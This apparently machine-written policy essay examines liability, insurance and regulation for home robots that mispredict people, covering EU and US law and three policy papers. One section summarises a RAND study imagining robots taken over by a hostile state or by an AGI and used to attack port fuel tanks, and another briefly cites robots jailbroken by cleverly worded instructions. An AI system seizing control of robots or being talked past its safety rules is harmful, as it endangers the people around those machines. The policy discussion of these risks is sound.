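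A delivery robot could broadcast a similar code, and a passer-by who photographed a collision could give the police the code too. China's proposed standard would give each humanoid a unique identifier, though an identifier need not be broadcast. In a private house, a visitor hit by a robot already knows whose it is, and a broadcast would mostly help burglars and advertisers learn that the family owns an expensive machine. A printed serial number and a protected log entry would be enough there. Some drone pilots object to broadcasting even outdoors, because an angry stranger can use the signal to find them. A federal appeals court rejected a privacy challenge to the American rule in 2022.

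Remote ID establishes which machine was present and where. Because it was not designed to explain the machine's decisions, it can supplement a black box but not replace one.

### The European claim

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces product liability rules from 1985. Member states must implement it in national law by 9 December 2026 (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*), and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*). A robot sold earlier normally stays under the old rules, which do not mention software and give claimants less help with proving their case.

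The directive makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they took every care. It counts software as a product, whether it is built into a robot or supplied separately, so the visitor could claim against the robot's maker and against another company whose forecaster caused the defect. Each would owe her the full amount, and they could divide the cost between themselves afterwards. Most humanoids come from China, and if the maker is outside the EU, she can claim against the importer or, failing that, certain other companies in the supply chain.

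The visitor has to prove that she suffered damage, that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Among other things, the court considers reasonably foreseeable use, safety requirements and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. A person standing still in a hallway is highly foreseeable, so the visitor has a good argument that the product was defective, however accurate the forecaster is on average.

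If the maker argues that an injured person suddenly stepped into the robot's path, she needs the robot's log to respond. Once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the maker to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable way, which helps when a log has 100,000 entries.

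Several presumptions then make proof easier. The court presumes a defect if:

- the maker fails to disclose the evidence,
- the robot breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

The maker would dispute the last of these by saying that the robot worked as designed and the unlikely 15% case occurred. The visitor could still rely on a further presumption, which applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure. She would then need to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

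The first presumption is weak where the maker never recorded the forecast, because the maker then has nothing to disclose. In 2019 an expert group advising the Commission proposed that a missing log should itself shift the burden of proof on whatever the log should have shown. The directive does not go that far. However, if the Machinery Regulation required the log, its absence breaches a safety requirement, and the visitor could argue that this triggers the second presumption. The maker would reply that a log helps investigators after an injury but does not prevent one.

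Suppose the robot was safe when it left the factory, but the update two days before the accident made its forecaster overconfident. Under the old rules, a maker could escape liability if the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. The new directive removes this defence where the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates within the maker's control. It also holds the maker responsible for learning that happens under the maker's control.

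DataGuidance explains that if an update or continuous learning substantially modifies a product, the law also treats the product as newly placed on the market then. This restarts the ten-year period after which claims normally expire, and could bring a robot sold in 2025 under the new directive. But the directive uses the threshold for substantial modification in product safety law where there is one, and an update that only makes the forecaster worse may not meet the Machinery Regulation's narrow definition.

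The maker can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. EU countries can restrict this defence in some circumstances. It should fail when the defect is a forecaster's confident mistake, since engineers have known about such mistakes for years, but it might succeed for a failure that nobody had ever seen in a learned system.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

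The visitor might also want to sue the robot's owner, who had told it to hurry and had put off a safety update for a month. The product directive covers only manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so she has to use national law, which differs widely. A French court can hold the person in control of an object liable without fault, while a German court would generally require her to prove that the owner was negligent.

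In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI. Courts could also have presumed that a defendant's breach of a duty of care caused an AI system's output, if the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced that output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

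Opponents had argued that the new product directive already covered most injuries, and it does cover the visitor's claim against the maker. The withdrawn proposal would have helped her only a little against the owner. Its presumption would have applied to private users only if they had materially interfered with the system's operation, or had failed to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to do so.

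Other claimants lost more. A care company that runs robots in its clients' homes is not a manufacturer, so if it ignores warnings and a robot injures a client, she must prove under national law how the company's carelessness affected a machine that she cannot inspect. The product directive also does not cover discrimination, invasion of privacy as such or purely financial loss, although a robot that makes predictions about people can cause any of these.

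### The American claim

In the United States, the claim would fall mainly under state law. The litigator writing on Mondaq sets out the three usual theories, none of which fits the hallway case neatly. A manufacturing defect means this particular robot departed from its design, for example because of a faulty sensor. Failure to warn is a weak theory for the visitor because she never saw the manual, although a warning might have led the owner to switch the robot off when guests came. The remaining theory is that the design itself was defective.

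For a design claim, courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. A Mondaq article questions whether anyone can identify "the design" of a neural network that rewrites itself as it learns. This is hard for a robot that changes its own parameters in each home, because no two robots would have the same design after a month. It is easier for a robot with a frozen network that the maker updates every few weeks, because the design is the version that was running in the hallway. The visitor's expert can compare that version with the previous one, or with the same software set to wait whenever the chance of a collision exceeds 1%.

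An injured visitor's case depends on getting the version of the robot's forecasting software that was running at the time of the accident. An American court can order the maker to produce it, and can penalise a company that destroys electronic evidence after it should have expected a lawsuit. But if the maker repairs the software a week after the accident, federal rules of evidence generally bar the visitor from using the repair as proof of a defect. The rule exists so that companies do not delay repairs for fear of lawsuits.

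A Mondaq article predicts that the first serious home-robot case will resemble the early lawsuits over Tesla's Autopilot, with long fights over data and attempts to blame the user. A 2025 Miami trial over a fatal Autopilot crash shows how much the data can matter. The plaintiffs said that Tesla had failed to produce crucial crash data, which their expert recovered from the car. The jury assigned Tesla a third of the blame, and the damages came to about $243 million, including a punitive award. A person with a broken wrist is unlikely to find a lawyer willing to pay for that kind of forensic work, so the European presumptions would probably help her more than the chance of a large American verdict.

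### Electronic persons and insurance

When blame is hard to divide among the maker, the software supplier, the remote operator and the owner, one solution would be to make the robot itself liable. The European Parliament's legal affairs committee suggested this in a draft report in May 2016. In a February 2017 resolution, the full Parliament asked the Commission to consider, among several options, giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the legal status of "electronic persons" responsible for repairing any damage they caused. It also asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register of robots.

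More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected to the proposal to give robots legal personality in an open letter in 2018. They thought that it overestimated what robots could do and argued that no existing model of legal personality fitted. Robots with the status of natural persons might acquire human rights, and the status of a company presupposes human beings who stand behind it and direct it. The argument about human rights is not very strong, since a legislature can grant a narrow status without the right to marry or vote. The argument about companies leads to the practical problem that a robot has no money unless a person or company gives it some.

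If a robot were legally a person but had no money, its status would shield its maker from liability, and someone it injured would win in court but collect no damages. A 1966 New York case shows how a similar arrangement protected a taxi owner. A pedestrian severely injured by a taxi found that the owner had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The court held that this did not by itself make the owner personally liable.

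Most later proposals have kept the insurance without giving robots legal personhood. The Commission's expert group concluded in 2019 that existing people and organisations can and should be held responsible for the harm. The legal scholar Gerhard Wagner argued that year that robot personhood would make sense only with compulsory insurance or minimum assets, because otherwise it would shield those responsible from liability. Parliament itself dropped the idea in October 2020 and instead proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, with compensation of up to €2 million for death or injury. The Commission did not adopt that plan.

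The visitor therefore depends on insurance that somebody bought voluntarily. EU rules on compulsory motor insurance cover land vehicles that can exceed 25 km/h, or 14 km/h if they weigh more than 25 kg, so a humanoid that moves at walking pace is too slow to be covered. According to a Mondaq article on American policies, a homeowner's policy might pay for a visitor's injury but probably not for the robot's unauthorised recording of her. Manufacturers' policies are rarely written for products that change after sale, and most cyber policies exclude bodily injury.

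Compulsory insurance would at least ensure that somebody could pay the victim. Britain's 2018 law on automated vehicles also requires the insurer to compensate the victim first and lets it recover the money afterwards from whoever was responsible. Under a similar rule for robots, an injured person would not have to wait for compensation while the companies involved argued about the robot's log.

The cost of insuring against injuries by a robot could be trivial or prohibitive. Suppose a home robot works two hours a day, or 730 hours a year, and an average injury costs €50,000. If the robot injures somebody once every ten million hours, the expected cost is under €4 a year. If it does so once every 100,000 hours, the expected cost is €365 a year. Insurers cannot yet tell which figure is closer, because makers do not have to publish their robots' injuries or working hours.

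## Proposals for robot-specific regulation and the case against them

A duty to publish injuries and working hours would require a new law about robots, and people disagree about whether robots need their own laws. Three recent papers argue that existing rules leave serious gaps, but they differ on which gaps to close first. Politicians in the United States have proposed many measures on humanoids, but few address the risk of a robot knocking somebody down.

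### Gaps in the existing rules

In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) sort the risks into four classes and assess how well US, EU and UK policy covers them. Few laws deal specifically with embodied AI, so the paper rates how well policy covers three related technologies: conventional robots, automated vehicles and software agents.

| Class | Risks | Coverage by existing policy |
|---|---|---|
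| Physical | Deliberate harm, accidents | At least partial |
| Informational | Privacy violations, misinformation | At least partial, except for misinformation from vehicles |
| Economic | Job losses, inequality, concentration of power | Seriously lacking |
| Social | Discrimination, unclear liability, lack of transparency, attachment to robots, upheaval in society | At least partial, except for attachment and upheaval |

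Of the 36 ratings, 16 are at the lowest level, and nine of those concern jobs, wealth and power. The most important issues when a robot predicts people badly are accidents, transparency and liability, and all three are at least partly covered. The ratings alone are therefore a weak argument for new safety law.

The specific gaps that Perlo and colleagues describe are more persuasive. No country has a process for certifying robots that may enter homes, schools and shops, and it is unclear which regulator would run one. Consumer-safety laboratories test features such as materials and locking mechanisms, and Perlo and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect them to evaluate a robot that learns. Few benchmarks exist, and no law requires manufacturers to run them. The rules on monitoring robots after sale are vague about who should do the monitoring and what they should be able to change. Perlo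 and colleagues also call the EU's two minimum periods for keeping records contradictory, but a manufacturer can satisfy both by keeping records for the longer period.

Perlo and colleagues assigned the ratings by their own judgement, without a scoring procedure that another team could repeat. Each rating also combines three jurisdictions, so European privacy law can improve a rating even though it does little for a family in Texas. They write as if notified bodies test machines generally, but most makers assess their own. They leave out military and police robots. They also leave out China, which has since acted on emotional attachment, one of the lowest-rated risks.

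They make five recommendations:

1. Governments should fund more safety research, including research on robots that work among other machines with different goals.
2. Robots should need certification before use. Makers would publish a "model card" with the training data, the benchmark results and the places the robot is designed for, and a driverless limousine would face stricter tests than a toy.
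3. Industry bodies should write standards faster than legislators can, and require a black box in each robot.
4. Legislators should settle who is liable when no person is in control, perhaps by naming a responsible company as Britain does for automated vehicles.
5. Governments should prepare for job losses and decide whether some places should be closed to robots altogether.

The second recommendation depends on progress with the first. A country that required certification now would have to use weak tests to certify forecasters or stop their sale. Perlo and colleagues also mention a stricter option, allowing the sale only of robots with a quantitative proof of safety. Such a proof would still depend on assumptions like the walking speed of 1.6 m/s.

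One of their suggestions on liability is that governments could resolve the conflict with the GDPR's right to human intervention by banning robots from situations where a person could not intervene. Taken literally, this goes too far. People are too slow to review a robot's movements, so the ban would cover almost any robot that moves among people. Their alternative, amending the GDPR to list situations where the right does not apply, seems more workable.

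### Governance lag

Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, focuses on delay more than on any particular robot. He uses "governance lag" to mean the delay between a measurable change in how companies use robots and a response from public institutions that can deal with its effects. His argument builds on a dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980, in which a technology is easiest to shape before its effects are known but hard to change by the time they are.

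Liu gives several reasons why robots could make this worse. Makers can use the same AI model in many kinds of machine, so an improvement could spread through software updates. Robots also take over tasks before they take over whole jobs. If they start carrying goods around a warehouse, the staff still pick and pack, and employment statistics show no change. The company that controls the model may also be far from the people who lose working hours or get hurt.

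As a result, governments may be late to notice the change, act on it and get help to people. Liu proposes a remedy for each delay and a mechanism to connect the remedies. Large users of robots would report regularly on where the robots work and which tasks they do. Each company in the supply chain would have duties that match what it controls. Reported figures above a set threshold would trigger a review, and a fund financed by employers or by a levy on robots would support retraining and wages.

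Liu's example is a warehouse company whose robots' working hours rise by more than 20% in a year while its workers' hours on the same tasks fall by more than 10%. If the robots go from 10,000 hours to 13,000 and the workers from 50,000 to 44,000, the company exceeds both thresholds, even if nobody has lost a job. Liu stresses that the thresholds are only illustrations. They would miss a warehouse where the robots made staff work faster without changing their hours.

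The evidence for a widening gap is still thin. Liu cites 295,045 new industrial robots in China in 2024, 54% of world demand, but acknowledges that these are mostly conventional machines and that there is little direct data on robots with general AI models. He argues that the lack of data is a reason to require reports. That is fair, but without the data his central claim is a forecast. The reports would include safety incidents and the version of the AI model, so an authority could notice if injuries rose after an update, but they would not measure how well robots predict people.

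### Hijacked robots

The third paper, *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, is about robots under hostile control. It describes what could happen if millions of robots were in use when somebody developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. A hostile state, or the AI itself, might take over many robots through a shared weakness in their software. In one scenario, robots and driverless vehicles carry explosives to the oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles block the roads so that emergency services cannot get through.

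RAND has since run a "Robot Insurgency" exercise four times with a simulated US National Security Council committee, as Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*. Exercises like this can show how officials might respond to such an attack, but not how likely it is. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about when AGI will arrive.

Their main design principle comes from cybersecurity. A robot should have only the hardware and software that its task requires, because a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. They also give examples of possible rules:

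- limits on speed, grip strength and range of motion
- software updates only while the robot is plugged into an authorised charging station
- radio signals that keep robots away from sensitive sites
- a ban on AGI in the software that controls a robot's movements
- a ban on weapons on civilian robots

Some of these proposals would do little harm. A home robot has to charge often, so updating it only at the charger would delay a safety fix by hours. Limiting its hardware could be more harmful, because a robot needs cameras and computing power to predict people. The fast forecasting software that Lu and colleagues developed relies on a graphics processor. If a regulator allowed a robot only the computing power it needs to carry boxes, the robot might be harder to hijack but more likely to walk into someone. To avoid this, the regulator would have to count predicting people as part of the robot's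 task.

Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty of bans. Companies may obey the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose, malicious makers will ignore it, and inspectors could not keep up with millions of machines. They find few, if any, restrictions that would apply everywhere without an economic cost, so they favour restrictions that vary by location. For example, a cleaning robot could work in most offices but not in a military command centre.

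### What to do first

Perlo and colleagues emphasize testing and certifying robots before use, and regard choosing a regulator as a starting point. Liu would first find out where robots are working, because his other remedies depend on that information. Vermeer and colleagues would weigh the economic cost of restrictions against security, and would set up an authority comparable to the Federal Aviation Administration before robots become widespread.

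These priorities differ because the proposals address different harms. Certification might have caught the flaw in the forecaster that sent the laundry robot into the visitor. Liu's reports cover large employers, so they would not include a collision in a private hallway. RAND's security rules would not have helped because nobody had hijacked the robot.

All three papers call for early action, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Perlo and colleagues cite the RAND paper and thank Liu for his input. Also, none of the three measures how often learning robots injure people. This lack of data is a reason to start with reporting, provided it includes injuries and covers homes. Without an injury rate, a certifier has little basis for setting a pass mark, and a regulator cannot tell whether a restriction would do more good than harm.

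### American policy on humanoids

The United States has no general law on humanoids. Several federal agencies have partial powers, depending on where the robot works and what it does:

| Agency | When it has a role |
|---|---|
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | A robot for the home has a dangerous defect |
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | A robot endangers employees |
| Food and Drug Administration | The robot is a medical device |
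| Federal Trade Commission | The maker deceives customers |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | The robot is a road vehicle |

OSHA has no specific standard for robots and relies on general rules, including the employer's duty to provide a safe workplace. These rules apply to humanoids too. Agility Robotics says that its Digit robot has been through OSHA's scheme for recognised testing laboratories. But a laboratory can only test against existing standards, and the standard for robots that must balance is still a draft. Jay Obernolte told a House hearing in April 2026 that the National Institute of Standards and Technology also helps to develop safety standards (*Opening Statement of Chairman Jay Obernolte*), but the institute cannot force makers to follow them.

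No agency has to approve a home humanoid's behaviour before sale. The robot's radio equipment does need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and the government has used this requirement to keep foreign robots out. On 28 July 2026 the FCC (2026) added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its list of equipment that threatens national security. New models on the list cannot get authorisation, so nobody can import or sell them. The FCC said hostile actors could use the robots for surveillance or control them remotely, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says imported robotics pose national security risks*.

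The rule depends on where a robot is made, not who makes it, according to Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026). The rule names no country, but lawyers widely understand it to be aimed at China, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*. Models that already had authorisation can stay on sale. A maker can also apply for an exemption from the Department of War, which considers security, supply chains and plans to manufacture in the United States. If a company made the same robot with the same forecaster in Shenzhen and in Ohio, the Shenzhen robot would need an exemption, and nobody would have to test whether either robot avoids people.

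The FCC's rule could make some robots less safe. A waiver allows certain software updates for foreign robots until at least January 2029. If the FCC lets the waiver lapse, owners could be left with prediction software that has known faults the maker is not allowed to fix.

Congress has mostly pursued the same concerns:

- A Senate bill of November 2025 would stop federal agencies and their contractors from buying robots developed by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, according to FedScoop's *House lawmakers lay groundwork to create robotics commission*.
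- The American Security Robotics Act, which Reuters' *Lawmakers Push Bill to Ban Government Use of Chinese Robots* (2026) describes, would ban the federal government from buying or using ground robots from adversary countries. It would not restrict consumers or private companies, as Fox News' *US targets Chinese robots over security fears* points out.
- In July 2026 the House passed a bill to ban the military from using Chinese robots, reports Chen (2026), in *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*. Other legislation would keep Chinese humanoids and four-legged robots out of critical infrastructure, according to IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026).
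- The National Commission on Robotics Act would create a temporary commission, with 18 members in the House version. Ripon Advance's *Young unveils bipartisan robotics bill to develop U.S. leadership strategy* (2026) gives its purpose as assessing American competitiveness and recommending ways to increase American leadership.

On 28 October 2026 President Trump declared that imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. He ordered trade talks and left tariffs for later.

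Safety has a small place in these efforts. The Congressional Robotics Caucus includes safety concerns and worker protections among its goals, alongside a national strategy and more investment, according to DLA Piper (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was already discussing a strategy with robot makers in December 2025, according to *Trump administration eyes national robotics strategy in effort to compete with China* (Culverhouse, 2025), but nine months later *Robotics roadmaps from around the world spotlight of the month* (IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, 2026) described American researchers and companies as still looking for a cohesive one. SCSP, a Washington think tank, recommends simpler regulation and a licensing system for trusted robots in its *Memorandum for President Trump on a National Robotics Strategy*.

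The security concern is legitimate, and the RAND paper also raises it. But a ban on foreign robots does not stop a domestically made robot from wrongly predicting that someone will step aside.

### Existing law may be enough

Opponents of robot-specific law can point out that existing law already covers most of what a robot might do wrong. A robot that breaks a visitor's wrist can be a defective product whether a neural network or a loose bolt caused the accident. Employers must keep workplaces safe whatever machines they use, and the EU's new liability directive explicitly covers software. Courts also apply general rules to accidents that have happened, whereas legislators writing rules for robots have to guess what the accidents will be. Even Liu writes that there is no regulatory vacuum. Some of the remaining risks come from the AI model itself, and a government could deal with those by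 regulating AI models in general.

This argument is convincing for compensation, at least where injured people can get the evidence, but less so for prevention. In Tempe, general traffic law and the threat of a lawsuit did not make Uber's engineers allow for people who cross away from a crosswalk, and nobody outside the company had to check whether they had. General rules also do not ensure that a home robot records its forecast or that its maker reports every collision with a person. Regulating AI models would not close these gaps either, because a model that answers every safety question correctly can still run on a robot that takes too long to stop.

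Market pressure could help, as Perlo and colleagues acknowledge, because makers can advertise a good safety record. But buyers cannot compare injury rates, because nobody publishes them, and visitors don't choose which robot they encounter.

### Early rules may fit the wrong machines

A law on humanoids could become outdated if the successful home robot turns out to have wheels. In 1865 the British Parliament required somebody to walk ahead of every steam engine on the road. The rule made some sense for heavy traction engines, but a version of it also applied to the light motor cars of the 1890s, until Parliament exempted them in 1896. An EU rule that is not yet in force has a similar problem, because its undefined term "self-evolving behaviour" is already a poor fit for neural networks that no longer learn once deployed.

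The FCC's listing may be another example. According to Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters*, the listing's definition depends on abilities such as moving, navigating and avoiding obstacles, so it covers more than humanoids. The Vanguard USA's *Trump picks trade talks over tariffs on robotics imports* (2026) reports that the FCC has granted Intel a one-year waiver to keep using and servicing certain automated vehicles in its chip factories.

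Legislators can reduce this risk by regulating what a robot does instead of its shape. A rule for any robot that passes closer to people because of a forecast would apply equally to robots with legs and robots with wheels. Legislators can also make rules easy to revise, as NHTSA did with its crash-reporting order, which it has amended three times and whose current version has an expiry date. One reason not to wait is that makers can change their designs more cheaply before they have sold a million robots. The objection is strongest against detailed technical requirements and weakest against accident reports, because these are useful whatever the robot looks like.

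### Compliance costs favour large firms

The cost of outside assessments could put a small company out of business even if its robot is safer than a large competitor's. Suppose an assessment costs €200,000. A company that sells 100 robots has to add €2,000 to the price of each one, while a company that sells 20,000 adds €10. If every monthly update also needs a €20,000 check, that adds €2,400 per robot each year for the small company and €12 for the large one.

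Privacy law offers some evidence that regulation can concentrate a market. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that, in the week after the GDPR came into force, websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% and were more likely to drop the smaller ones. The suppliers' market became 17% more concentrated. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, although it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. Websites can change suppliers much more easily than a factory can change robots, so the figures may not carry over.

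Governments can lower these costs without dropping the duties. Liu would scale the duties to the number of robots in use and the risk, so a small trial would face lighter requirements than a national rollout. A small manufacturer could also buy a person detector that a notified body has already assessed. Reporting costs even less, judging by NHTSA's estimate for its crash-reporting order.

Relying on lawsuits can also favour large firms. A big company can survive a €5 million judgment and knows which lawyers to hire, while a start-up may go bankrupt before it pays the victim. Perlo and colleagues add that uncertainty about how courts will treat autonomous machines could discourage manufacturers.

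### Physical limits slow the risk

One argument for waiting is that robots spread slowly, so regulators have several years to watch and learn before they write any rules. A chatbot can reach millions of people in a week, but somebody has to build, ship and charge each robot, and its motors wear out. Liu notes that businesses also have to pay for the machines, certify them and redesign work around them. Third Way's *Are Robots the New Chatbots* observes that embodied AI is developing more gradually than chatbots. Makers have sold few full-size humanoids for professional use, and robots still fail often in unfamiliar homes.

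The slow start limits the number of robots, but not how fast a fault can spread among them. If 50,000 home robots each work two hours a day, the fleet works 100,000 hours a day. An update that introduces an error that injures someone once every 100,000 hours would then cause about one injury a day from the first day. A short battery life reduces the hours of exposure, but a robot can still fall on someone in its first minute of work.

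The number of robots is also growing quickly, especially in China. Robbins (2026), who leads an American industry association for uncrewed vehicles and robots, told Congress that robots are "no longer confined to controlled industrial settings". Perlo and colleagues cite research in which people got commercially available robots to break their safety rules by wording instructions cleverly. They also cite reports that injuries rose at industrial sites after AI-controlled robots arrived, though these sites may also have become busier, which could explain some of the increase. Physical limits are a good reason to delay the most expensive rules, but they don't justify waiting to collect data.

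### Comparing the options

The main options differ in how much an authority has to know about a robot's predictions before it can act.

| Option | What the authority must know about the predictions | Who bears the cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory certification | How often they are wrong in each kind of place, again after each update | Makers, then buyers | The robot meets a situation that the tests left out |
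| Operator licensing | Little, but the operator must know when not to rely on them | Care companies, fleet owners and other operators | The operator cannot react in time |
| National test laboratory | As much as for certification, with access to the software | Taxpayers, or makers through fees | It falls behind the updates, or makers train robots to pass its tests |
| Restricted places of use | Almost nothing | People who have to do without the robot | The robot injures somebody in a permitted place |
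| Liability alone | Nothing before sale; after an accident, the forecast and the software version | Injured people at first, then makers and insurers | The evidence is gone, the maker is bankrupt or nobody sues |

Drones show how operator licensing can work. Perlo and colleagues explain that the EU requires a remote pilot to take responsibility for every flight, and that pilots of autonomous drones must pass theoretical and practical courses. But authorities often accept a pilot's own declaration that a flight poses little danger to people nearby. A similar licence would suit a care company with trained staff better than a family, whose members are unlikely to take a course before using a robot for housework.

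Liability alone gives makers too little reason to be careful if many injured people never claim. Suppose an average injury costs €50,000, but only one victim in five recovers that sum. The maker then expects to pay €10,000 per injury. If a better forecaster would cost €20,000 for each injury it prevents, the maker saves money by not installing it, even though installing it would save society a net €30,000 per injury prevented. Mandatory reporting would help because more victims could prove their claims.

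Restricting where robots may work is a sensible first step because it requires the least knowledge, and it can produce the evidence that certification needs. If 1,000 robots each worked 2,000 hours a year in care homes and caused no serious injuries, then by the rule of three their rate of serious injury would be below about one in 670,000 hours, with 95% confidence. A national laboratory would struggle to carry out two million hours of realistic testing in a year. The authority could then allow the robots into more places, but it would need fresh evidence for family homes because care homes have few toddlers.
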